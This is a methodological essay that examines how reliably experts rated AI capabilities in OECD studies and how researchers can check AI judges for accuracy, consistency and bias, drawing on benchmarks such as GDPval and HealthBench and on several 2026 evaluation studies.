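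The experts agreed fairly well about literacy. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that on 48 of the 57 questions, at least two-thirds of the experts who answered yes or no gave the same answer. This count treats answers of 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, and leaves out "Maybe" and "Don't know", which made up a fifth of the literacy answers. When the OECD gave hesitant answers less weight, the number of questions with a two-thirds majority fell to 30.

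The experts agreed much less about numeracy. After the four specialists had added their ratings, the 15 experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions. Fifteen people tossing coins would have reached one on about 17. Most of the experts were consistently optimistic or consistently pessimistic rather than guessing, and the two camps nearly cancelled each other out.

In its account of the 2021 round, the OECD describes five experts who rated AI negatively on almost every numeracy question and four who were mostly positive. (It counts four of each in its methodology chapter, and five negative and four positive among all 15 experts in its results chapter.) The standard deviation of the 11 experts' average ratings was 35.1 points. It would have been about 33 points if their averages had been evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. For literacy and science, the standard deviation was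 between 14.5 and 17.3 points.

In their account of how the OECD developed its methods, Baret, Révai and colleagues report that kappa was generally low across the studies, but they don't give the values. Kappa can be low when most answers are the same, but that can't be the main explanation for numeracy, where the other figures also show strong disagreement.

The numeracy experts were also more confident. Only 12% of their answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know", compared with 20% for literacy, so researchers who judged the ratings by confidence alone would have trusted the wrong set.

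### Why AI seemed to get worse at numeracy

The OECD counted AI as able to solve a question if most of the experts who answered yes or no said yes. By this measure, AI's score fell between 2016 and 2021–22 by 16 percentage points on numeracy questions of upper-middle difficulty and by 35 points on the hardest ones. The score depended on very small majorities, often of a single vote, and it fell even though AI had not become worse at arithmetic.

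If five experts say no to every question and four say yes, the majority view is that AI can solve none of the questions. If an optimist then replaces one of the pessimists, the majority view is that AI can solve all of them, although the share of yes answers has risen only from 44% to 56%. Five of the 11 panel members had changed since 2016, so the makeup of the panel could easily have affected the result. The hardest group also had only six questions, one of which had no majority either way, so each of the other five was worth 20 percentage points.

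With the same method, AI's literacy score rose from 55% to 80%. The OECD treats this as real progress, which seems right because language models had improved a great deal and the experts agreed much more closely. But the method alone can't show whether a change in the score comes from AI or from the panel. The six returning experts could have helped separate the two by rating the 2016 systems again in 2021, so that the OECD could compare those ratings with their original ones.

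### Different systems in mind

In one numeracy question, test takers use a salesperson's logbook to work out how much the company owes her for her last trip. The answer is the number of miles times a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount. Some experts said developers could train a system to read tables like this one, so they gave high ratings. Others said a single system would have to handle this question and all the others, including those with maps, graphs and pictures, so they gave low ratings. Both groups may have been right about the systems they had in mind.

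The instructions told the experts to imagine a single system for all the numeracy questions, but some didn't. If they had first rated three or four practice questions and explained their answers, the misunderstanding would probably have come to light before they rated 113 questions instead of afterwards.

A second problem was that some questions tested abilities other than numeracy. In 2016, the experts gave their lowest rating to a question that asks people to count bottles in a picture. That rating is a misleading measure of AI's numeracy, because counting is easy for a computer. The experts doubted that AI could recognise the bottles, many of which were hidden by packaging.

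The OECD gave the four specialists more information about the test and nine sample questions. It also asked them to describe a system that could do the whole test, and replaced the $1 million limit with the budget of a major commercial project. The specialists understood which questions the system had to handle. The standard deviation of their averages was 24.0, which is lower than 35.1, but with only four people the difference could easily be due to chance.

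The four experts still disagreed because they treated the imaginary year of development differently. Three gave middling or high ratings because they expected a team to succeed within that year. The fourth gave low ratings because existing systems couldn't do the test, but agreed that AI would probably manage it within a year. Their ratings were very different even though they expected much the same outcome. The OECD concluded that it should shorten the time frame. Naming specific systems and a reference date would have been clearer still.

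The OECD describes results like these as quantitative disagreement with qualitative agreement. The discussions helped explain the ratings, but the experts didn't rate the questions again after clearing up the misunderstandings, so it is unclear whether their scores would have matched. Some of the agreement may also have come from politeness.

### School science and a larger panel

For its science study, the OECD used 20 published questions from PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. It first asked 12 experts from its core group to rate AI on these questions, then recruited a larger panel to see whether the result would change.

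The OECD had difficulty recruiting experienced researchers. According to Baret and colleagues, it approached 170, of whom 44 replied and 18 completed the survey. The other 15 members of the new panel were graduate students. The OECD randomly assigned different incentives to the 44 researchers who had replied. More than half of those offered only an €800 fee finished the survey, but fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship did.

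| Science questions | Core experts' average confidence | New experts' average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded that the larger panel added little and decided to rely on small groups in future. The two panels' results follow the same pattern, but the gap between them grows to 11 points on the hard questions, where one panel thought AI would probably succeed and the other thought it would probably fail. The size of the panel may not explain the gap, because the new experts used a different scale, received no materials in advance and couldn't talk to one another.

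The decision still makes sense because large panels are expensive and can't remove errors that most experts share. But similar averages from two panels are only weak evidence that either average is accurate. The OECD needed to test a real system to check the ratings' accuracy.

### The check against GPT-3.5

In 2023, the OECD compared the experts' ratings for 16 of the science questions with answers from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in March 2022, before the experts gave their ratings. GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the questions.

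| | GPT-3.5 solved it | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Experts' average below 50% | 1 | 2 |

The experts' average rating was on the correct side of 50% for 13 of the 16 questions (81%). They narrowly missed the other three, giving an average of 47% to a question that GPT-3.5 solved, and 55% and 62% to two that it failed. The OECD concludes that experts can correctly assess current AI despite being uncertain about many things.

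The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Anyone who said AI could solve every question would have been right 12 times, only one fewer than the experts. The experts' averages were below 50% for three questions, and GPT-3.5 failed two of those. If the experts had picked three questions at random, they would have done at least that well 14% of the time. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 57% to 93%.

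GPT-3.5 was also an imperfect criterion. It was a general-purpose model, while the experts were rating a system that developers had adapted to the test. A correct answer from GPT-3.5 showed that AI could solve the question, but an adapted system might also have solved questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The experts may therefore have been right about the two questions on which they seemed to overrate AI, and the comparison is better at identifying experts who are too pessimistic than those who are too optimistic. GPT-3.5 may also have had an unfair advantage, because the questions were already public and could have been in its training data.

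The comparison uses the panel's averages, so it doesn't show which experts were accurate. An average of 60% could come from ten people who all answered about 60%, or from six who were certain of success and four who were certain of failure.

A check like this would have been more useful on the numeracy questions, where two camps of experts gave opposite answers and a test could have shown which was closer to the truth. The OECD did have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tested on PISA mathematics questions, but the experts had rated numeracy questions from the adult survey. The science check was still worth doing because it was the only time in these studies that the OECD compared its experts' ratings with a system's answers to the same questions. The experts did reasonably well on it.

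### Occupational tasks

The July 2022 study of occupational tasks covered much more varied work, including nursing, metalworking and product design. The average confidence for a task ranged from 10% to 92%. At least seven of the 12 experts gave the same yes or no answer on 9 of the 13 tasks. The majority thought AI could do four of these and couldn't yet do five. Kalamova calls this full consensus, but a majority of seven can leave five people who disagree or are unsure.

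The length of the task descriptions may have affected the ratings. Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. One short description asked for a 3D computer model without saying what the object was, so an expert could imagine anything from a cup to a car. The experts also rated the manicure higher than chemical waving, and the manicure had the shorter description. Kalamova points out that a manicure may also be easier and safer for a robot. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving half the experts a short description of a task and the other half a long one.

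Experts' backgrounds may matter too. The four robotics specialists were more confident on average than the other eight experts. They may have known about recent advances that the others had missed, or they may have been optimistic about their own field. Because there were only four of them, the difference could also be due to chance.

The experts liked that, after the overall rating, the survey listed the steps in each task and asked which ones AI could do independently. This let an expert say, for example, that AI could choose the right materials for a beauty treatment but couldn't place rods in a client's hair.

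In September 2022, the OECD asked experts to rate nine of these tasks again, this time in terms of the abilities they required. It took 18 categories of ability, such as sensory perception and fine motor skills, from the consulting firm McKinsey and selected a few for each task. The experts rated AI on three levels for each ability, then rated how much of that ability a human worker would need.

The experts found this confusing. For instance, the example for the lowest level of language generation was web search results, which illustrate finding information better than writing it. Many experts answered "Don't know". A trial with two or three people would probably have exposed these problems. Because the scale had changed, the OECD also couldn't use the second round to check whether experts gave the same ratings twice.

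### How the studies compare with Baker and O'Neil's advice

The comparison below covers only the 2021 and 2022 panels, because the 2016 pilot came before Baker and O'Neil's chapter. The OECD's accounts of those panels describe no qualification test, no criterion ratings for training the experts and no repeated questions to check their consistency.

| Advice | What the OECD did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
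| Use a scale, not yes or no | Used percentages, but converted literacy and numeracy answers to yes or no for its main results | Adopted |
| Ask for an overall rating, then rate the parts | Did this for occupational tasks in July 2022 | Partly adopted |
| Choose experts with mixed backgrounds who will return | Recruited from several fields of AI and kept a core group | Adopted |
| Consider asking about particular systems | Asked about current techniques in general, and later had some experts describe a system | Not adopted |
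| Try out the rubric with separate experts | Discussed revised instructions with some of the 2021 panel before using them | Partly adopted |
| Train raters on separate examples with criterion ratings | Gave written instructions and, later, sample questions | Not adopted |
| Test raters before the study | Describes no test | Not adopted |
| Repeat some examples | Describes no repeats | Not adopted |
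| Control how fast raters work | Let experts work at their own pace before a deadline | Not adopted |
| Don't let raters discuss and change their scores | Held discussions and invited the 2021 panel to change their scores | Reversed |

The OECD knew about methods that test experts first. Baret and colleagues describe two, the Classical method and IDEA, which give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. They warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the process may alienate experts. Only 18 of 170 researchers completed a survey, so it is understandable that the OECD didn't want to turn any away.

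If pessimists had supplied the criterion ratings, a qualification test might also have failed most of the optimists and so hidden the experts' split over numeracy. That would have been fair to experts who had ignored the instruction to imagine one system, but not to those who had followed it and expected more of AI.

Repeating questions would have been much easier. If the OECD had repeated five of the 113 literacy and numeracy questions, the experts would have had about 4% more work, and nobody would have needed to know the right answers. Without repeats, it is impossible to tell how much of the milder disagreement, such as the disagreement about literacy, came from experts who would have answered differently on another day.

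The OECD reversed Baker and O'Neil's rule about discussion, but this didn't harm the 2021 ratings because nobody changed a score. It kept 11 independent sets of ratings and also learned why they differed. Other researchers could get the same result deliberately by locking the scores before the discussion starts. If the discussion reveals a misunderstanding, they can correct the instructions and collect a second, separate set of ratings.

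The check that Baker and O'Neil put last, agreement between raters, also proved useful. Low agreement alerted the OECD to the numeracy problem and gave it good reason to find out what the experts were imagining, though it couldn't show which camp was right.

### From expert ratings to test results

When the experts explained their ratings, they kept referring to AI systems' results on existing tests. Baret and colleagues say this was one reason the OECD began to use those results directly. Experts would now spend more of their time choosing tests and interpreting the results.

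There are thousands of AI tests, and it isn't always clear what they measure. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo therefore had four students in AI-related subjects rate 36 tests and competitions on 18 features. The features included whether a test was realistic, whether scoring was automatic and whether it measured a general capability or performance on one task. The tests ranged from ImageNet, in which systems identify objects in photographs, to a football competition for robots.

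This study followed Baker and O'Neil's advice on trying out a rubric more closely. All four students rated the first 13 tests, and discussions during this stage helped refine the rubric. Two students then rated each of the remaining 23. But the first 13 tests also counted towards the final results, and the students changed some of their later ratings after discussion. The study had no criterion ratings, so it couldn't show whether the students' ratings were right.

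Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that raters can apply the features fairly reliably. The students agreed consistently on several features, such as whether a test was meant for research and whether it measured a system at one moment or as it developed. But nearly all the tests were for research, and nearly all measured a system at one moment, so the students could have agreed on these features without reading carefully.

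Agreement was much lower on features that required more interpretation. On five of them, the students disagreed on a third to a half of the tests. One of the five was whether a test measured a capability or a task, where the tests were almost evenly divided. Recognising objects in photographs, for example, could reasonably count as either. The agreement figures also combine tests rated by four people with tests rated by two, who are more likely to be unanimous. If everyone guessed on a two-way choice, two people would agree half the time and four would all agree one time in eight.

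### The AI Capability Indicators

In June 2025, the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on nine scales of five levels each. Some scales cover mental and social abilities, such as language, creativity and problem-solving, and others cover vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 describes AI that can match every aspect of the human ability. Each rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably.

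The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* reports that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop its AI capability scales, and that 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD thanks Baker and O'Neil among those who gave reviews or advice. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that language models such as GPT-4o reached level 3 for language, while AI was at level 2 for manipulation and robotic intelligence.

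The new method gives experts firmer evidence, but it still depends on their judgement. They must decide whether a test result is good enough to count as robust and reliable performance. They also fill the gaps where suitable tests don't exist, as in social interaction, creativity and the upper levels of some scales, and these ratings are the hardest to check. A single published level also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, whereas the numeracy study showed that they were split into two camps.

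In May 2026, the OECD extended the indicators to jobs. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels that different occupations require. Office and administrative support jobs had the smallest gaps, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, which adds that the measure doesn't forecast job losses. A mistake in one of the nine ratings now matters more because it affects the result for every occupation that needs that ability.

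An outdated rating would have the same effect. The 2025 ratings were about seven months old when the OECD published them, and it planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed keeping them current as one of two priorities for the year.

The OECD also planned to launch a panel of experts in 2026, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists. The experts would answer a monthly survey about abilities that public tests don't yet cover. This schedule would make it easy to repeat a few questions about systems that haven't changed, which would show how consistent each expert is. The OECD could also include questions that a forthcoming test will settle, then see which experts were right.

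## Putting AI judges through the same checks

The OECD had trouble finding experts to fill in a survey, and grading AI outputs takes far more of an expert's time. For each model in GDPval, OpenAI collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 grades, each taking over an hour, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Many studies therefore use an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs against a rubric.

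Researchers can run the same checks on an AI judge as on a person:

| Check | How to run it on an AI judge |
|---|---|
| Criterion agreement | Use examples that nobody used to write or revise the judge's prompt |
| Consistency | Score the same outputs again, then reword the prompt or change the order of the answers |
| Agreement with other raters | Compare the judge with qualified people who score independently |
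| Checks during the study | Repeat the whole qualification test whenever the model or prompt changes |

Some of these checks are easier to run on AI judges than on people. Separate runs share no memory, so researchers can repeat an example without waiting weeks. A judge can also take a 500-example test without getting tired, although experts still have to supply the 500 criterion ratings.

### The graders behind GDPval and HealthBench

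The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI recruited other experts from the same occupations as graders and had them justify their rankings in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues then measured how well the graders agreed.

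OpenAI also built an AI judge from its GPT-5 model. The judge's agreement with the human graders was 66%, compared with 71% between human graders. A preference for the AI system's work is graded 1, a preference for the human's work 0 and a tie 0.5. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two grades, so a tie and a preference count as partial agreement.

The five-point gap between the humans and the AI judge is larger after correcting for chance. Two graders who chose among the three grades at random would average 56% on this measure. Correcting for that, as kappa does, gives 0.34 for the humans and 0.23 for the AI judge, which is a third lower. If ties are rare, chance agreement is closer to 50% and the judge's figure is about a quarter lower than the humans'. Patwardhan and colleagues say that the usual coefficients are less applicable because the grades are ordered, but weighted kappa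 and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle ordered grades.

The judge agreed less with experts when grading the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models often favour their own answers. That is a serious problem for a test that compares OpenAI's models with its competitors'. The judge also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access. OpenAI doesn't consider the judge a full substitute for experts.

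HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, gives its AI judge a narrower job. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion a point value. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The judge, GPT-4.1, only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

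Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used this judge in *Does the Citation Matter?* to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. They had 41,180 criteria to check and no clinicians among their coders. Before grading the summaries, they tested the judge on 3,000 examples that physicians had already graded. Its macro-F1 was 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

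Agreement between physicians is a fairly low standard. If the two answers were equally common and the errors were balanced, 0.681 would mean that two physicians agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The physicians' grades also cover only 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, so they are weaker evidence of how the judge handles a criterion that a physician wrote for a single question.

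### Tuning and testing on the same examples

Researchers usually train an AI judge by revising its prompt. They have it score some examples, see where its scores differ from the criterion, and change the wording. Reporting its agreement on those same examples is the same mistake as qualifying a human trainee on the practice set.

Choosing the best of several prompts and reporting its score on the same examples inflates the result, even if the judge hasn't memorized any answers. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts on 50 examples, and each prompt would match the criterion 70% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will match about 82% of these examples by luck, then fall back to about 70% on new ones. In practice, prompts for the same model produce many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

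In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models make more mistakes when asked to turn false facts into sentences. They scored 540 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and used them to tune a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.555 on those outputs but only 0.350 on a separate test set of 108. Kimi K3, given the same final prompt, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second. One would expect this if the researchers had fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's particular mistakes, although with only 108 test outputs, some of the difference could be due to chance.

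The choice of judge also changed the study's main result. Kimi scored sentences based on false facts 0.049 points lower than those based on true ones, while DeepSeek scored them 0.177 points lower, a gap more than three times as large. Researchers could not have predicted this from DeepSeek's agreement rate on the tuning examples, where it was within one point of the human score 81% of the time. They should compare the judge's average signed error across the groups in their study, because an error that affects one group more than another can be mistaken for a real difference between the groups.

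Other studies have also kept tuning and testing apart. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade creative work by 280 students. They used 100 submissions to revise the prompt and the rubric, and the other 180 to test the judge. Its agreement with experts had a kappa of 0.66 on individual items and a correlation of 0.88 on total scores. The second figure is higher partly because errors on separate items cancel out when added together. In the German counselling study, Hallmen and André went further and tested their system on conversations from a course that had supplied none of its training data.

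Examples inside the prompt can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which the answers stayed the same and only the mix of "yes" and "no" examples changed. With mostly "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 points above it on another. With mostly "no" examples, its rate stayed close to the human one. The experiment used only one "no"-heavy group of examples for each set of questions, so the asymmetry needs more testing, but balancing the examples is still an easy precaution.

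### What repeat runs can miss

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 4,210 comments that surgeons made to trainees during operations. GPT-4o rated each comment from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as clarity and urgency. Two people with knowledge of the field trained on 30 comments and then scored 30 others. The weighted kappa between them ranged from 0.44 to 0.79, while the kappa between two runs of GPT-4o ranged from 0.92 to 1.00.

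Two runs of one model are like one person scoring twice, so the fair comparison is with intra-rater consistency, not with agreement between two people. Kocielnik and colleagues also set the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in its output, so a repeat run mostly shows that the software gives the same answer to the same input. These results therefore don't establish that the AI judge was more reliable than the people.

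Making small changes to the input is a harder test than repeating it unchanged. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers judges that choose the better of two answers. On one set of questions, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally repeatable, with alphas of 0.979 and 0.978. But when the two answers swapped places, Qwen's verdict changed on 37% of the questions and Gemini's on 2%.

The same thing can happen when a judge sees different evidence. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models rate how carefully developers had built 30 AI agents, based on the agents' code and documentation. The judges repeated 27 of the 30 ratings when they saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 when the selection of evidence changed. Some of those changes may have been justified, since a newly included file can contain a safeguard the judges had not seen. But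 a published rating would still depend heavily on which files the researchers chose.

A judge can also be too stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges kept their verdicts after harmless edits and changed them after small edits that altered the quality being judged. The judges scored 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to the edits that mattered. Researchers should therefore include pairs of examples that deserve different scores. For example, they could replace one correct citation in a legal memo with a false one and see whether the accuracy score falls.

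The more consistent of two judges can be the less accurate one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3% of the time, but Qwen's scores were closer to the human ratings. On mathematics questions, the correlation with those ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen.

### Why more copies don't help much

Running a judge 20 times and taking the most common score removes random variation between runs, but not the errors that come from its training and prompt. Different models can also share errors.

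*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI judges with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which AI systems played both counsellor and client. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each scored every session three times, and eight to ten of the experts scored each session.

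All four judges gave higher overall scores than the experts did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini. Averaging the four judges' scores would still leave a difference of 1.5 points. Repeatability varied with the judge and the quality being scored, and the intraclass correlation for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96.

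The judges also ranked the counsellors differently from the experts, so subtracting 1.5 points wouldn't solve the problem. The experts gave sessions an average of 3.22 when GPT-4-turbo had detailed counselling instructions and 2.39 when it had minimal ones. GPT-5.5 reversed the order, with averages of 4.14 and 4.61. Fable 5 did the same, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 by a very small margin. A developer who relied on any of these three would have chosen the worse counsellor by the experts' standard. In their written reasons, the judges often gave credit for a respectful tone and quick planning, while the experts criticised shallow responses to the client's emotions.

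The experts' ratings were an imperfect standard. Kiuchi and colleagues did not give the experts a calibration exercise, because training people to use the full version of the rating scale takes about 40 hours. The intraclass correlation for one expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five measures, including overall quality. The average of nine experts would have a reliability of roughly 0.7 to 0.75. That is high enough to take the reversed ranking seriously, but a trained panel might have given different scores.

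Agreement among AI judges can also hide uncertainty about the right answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people scored how comprehensively language models had reasoned about human rights cases. Agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the people. Each AI judge's correlation with the people's average score was only 0.16 to 0.33.

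These low correlations don't prove that the judges were wrong. If one person's scores had a reliability of 0.09, the average of three people's scores would have a reliability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The study needed more reliable criterion ratings to show which judges were accurate.

### "As close to humans as humans are to each other"

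Researchers often approve an AI judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. This sounds fair, but the test becomes very weak when people agree poorly. Suppose humans and AI judges answer yes/no questions, with both answers equally common and independent errors:

| Each human is right | Two humans agree | An AI judge that is right 60% of the time agrees with a human | An AI judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with a human |
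|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 86% |
| 70% | 58% | 54% | 68% |
| 55% | 50.5% | 51% | 54.5% |

The bad judge clearly fails when the humans are right 90% of the time, but passes when they are right 55% of the time. In the second case, its agreement with the humans is only 3.5 percentage points below the excellent judge's, so the researchers would need a very large sample to tell the two judges apart.

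*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models give in to challenges to what they know, compared an AI judge with two human raters. The two people judged whether a model had held its position, and their kappa was 0.395. The AI judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. The study attributes these figures mainly to ambiguous cases, not to a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but a judge that is wrong about many of those cases could produce the same figures. The comparison also used only 30 examples, so the kappa between humans is very uncertain.

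Globerson and colleagues applied the same test to an AI judge of workplace skills. They had 188 young adults work on group tasks with AI teammates, and two education specialists rated how well the participants resolved conflicts and managed projects. Even after several rounds of calibration, kappas between the specialists were only 0.45 to 0.64. The AI judge agreed with the specialists about equally well, so the researchers used it alone for the rest of the analysis. However, they had used human ratings to fit the statistical model that produced the judge's final scores. The judge could therefore have learned the specialists' consistent mistakes along with their good judgements, and repeating those mistakes would raise its measured agreement with the same specialists.

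**Averaging the human scores** can also make the test easier. In the surgical study, Kocielnik and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the average of the two people's scores, which contains less random error than either person's scores alone. A fairer comparison is with a third person as good as the first two, who would also agree better with the average. If kappa behaves like a correlation, r between the two people becomes r/√((1 + r)/2) for the third:

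| Quality | Two humans | GPT-4o and the human average | Estimate for a third human and the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Urgency | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Timeliness | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Reflection | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o beats the figure for two humans on four of the six qualities, but the estimate for a third human on only two. With 30 comments, none of these differences is certain. GPT-4o does best relative to the people on timeliness, the quality on which they agreed least.

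Combining different scales can make a judge look good even if it learns almost nothing from the examples. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated eight people and a version of GPT-5 in parallel to rate teaching in Hong Kong kindergartens. The people attended a two-day course and then practised on two sets of five videos, with feedback after each set. GPT-5 received the manual and 16 lesson transcripts, half of them with human scores. It scored the other half before receiving the human scores for those lessons. The researchers then compared the people and GPT-5 on 71 new lessons.

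Across all ten aspects of teaching, GPT-5's weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.681, just inside the range of 0.672 to 0.861 for the human raters. But within each aspect, its correlation with the human scores was only 0.03 to 0.44. The overall kappa is high because some aspects nearly always score higher than others. The human average was 7.0 out of 7 for the absence of a negative climate and 2.4 for developing concepts. A rater who gave every lesson the average score for each aspect, without seeing any of the lessons, would get an overall kappa of about 0.8 with quadratic weights.

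GPT-5 had only transcripts, so it couldn't account for facial expressions or movement around the room. Fong and colleagues sensibly recommend it for preliminary screening and feedback to teachers, not as a replacement for trained observers.

An AI judge's passing the test means more when people agree well with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across three kinds of judgement. The AI judges' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84. Comparing the judges with combined labels again gives them some advantage, but a judge with little understanding of the task would be unlikely to do this well.

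### Stricter tests for replacing people

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison with humans into a formal statistical test. Researchers take several human scores for each example, replace one with the AI judge's score and check whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. They repeat this with thousands of random samples. The judge passes if the results rule out, with reasonable confidence, a fall larger than the researchers are willing to accept.

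Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 collections of human ratings. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. The researchers also found that about 100 examples were often enough. These results suggest that a judge that works for one task may not work for another.

The test is still lenient when human agreement is low. By default, it lets disagreement (1 minus alpha) rise by up to 10%. If the humans' alpha is 0.90, the panel that includes the AI judge has to stay above 0.89. If the humans' alpha is 0.20, that panel only has to stay above 0.12, so it could lose nearly 40% of the original agreement and still pass. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which seems too low a minimum for replacing expert raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes an earlier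 method, warns that researchers could misuse that method by deliberately comparing an AI judge with weak human raters.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a better human comparison. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics independently used them to check 159 answers. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided whenever those two disagreed. To pass, the AI judge's macro-F1 score had to reach the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or its 95% confidence interval had to include their average.

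The second way of passing becomes easier when researchers check fewer answers, because the interval widens. A safer rule would require the whole interval to lie above a minimum that the researchers choose in advance.

The results of these tests also depend on who supplies the human ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks). The crowdworkers' average scores were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the gap. They apparently applied a different standard. Anyone who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say who the humans were and how they qualified.

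### When the model changes

Replacing the model behind an AI judge is like replacing a rater, even if the prompt stays the same. Kocielnik and colleagues gave their surgical rubric to two other models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-Next, whose average kappas with GPT-4o were only 0.53 and 0.60. The researchers recommend checking a new model against human raters before using it.

They also knew whether each trainee had changed what he or she was doing after a comment, which gave them a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the comments. Given one comment that led to a change and one that didn't, a statistical model ranked the pair correctly 74% of the time using GPT-4o's scores, and 73% of the time using scores from either of the other two AI models. The three sets of scores were therefore about equally useful for predicting trainees' behaviour, even though the AI models could give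 the same comment different scores.

If a company withdraws the model behind an AI judge in the middle of a study, the researchers should qualify a replacement and rescore all the outputs with it, so that every AI system in the study has the same judge.
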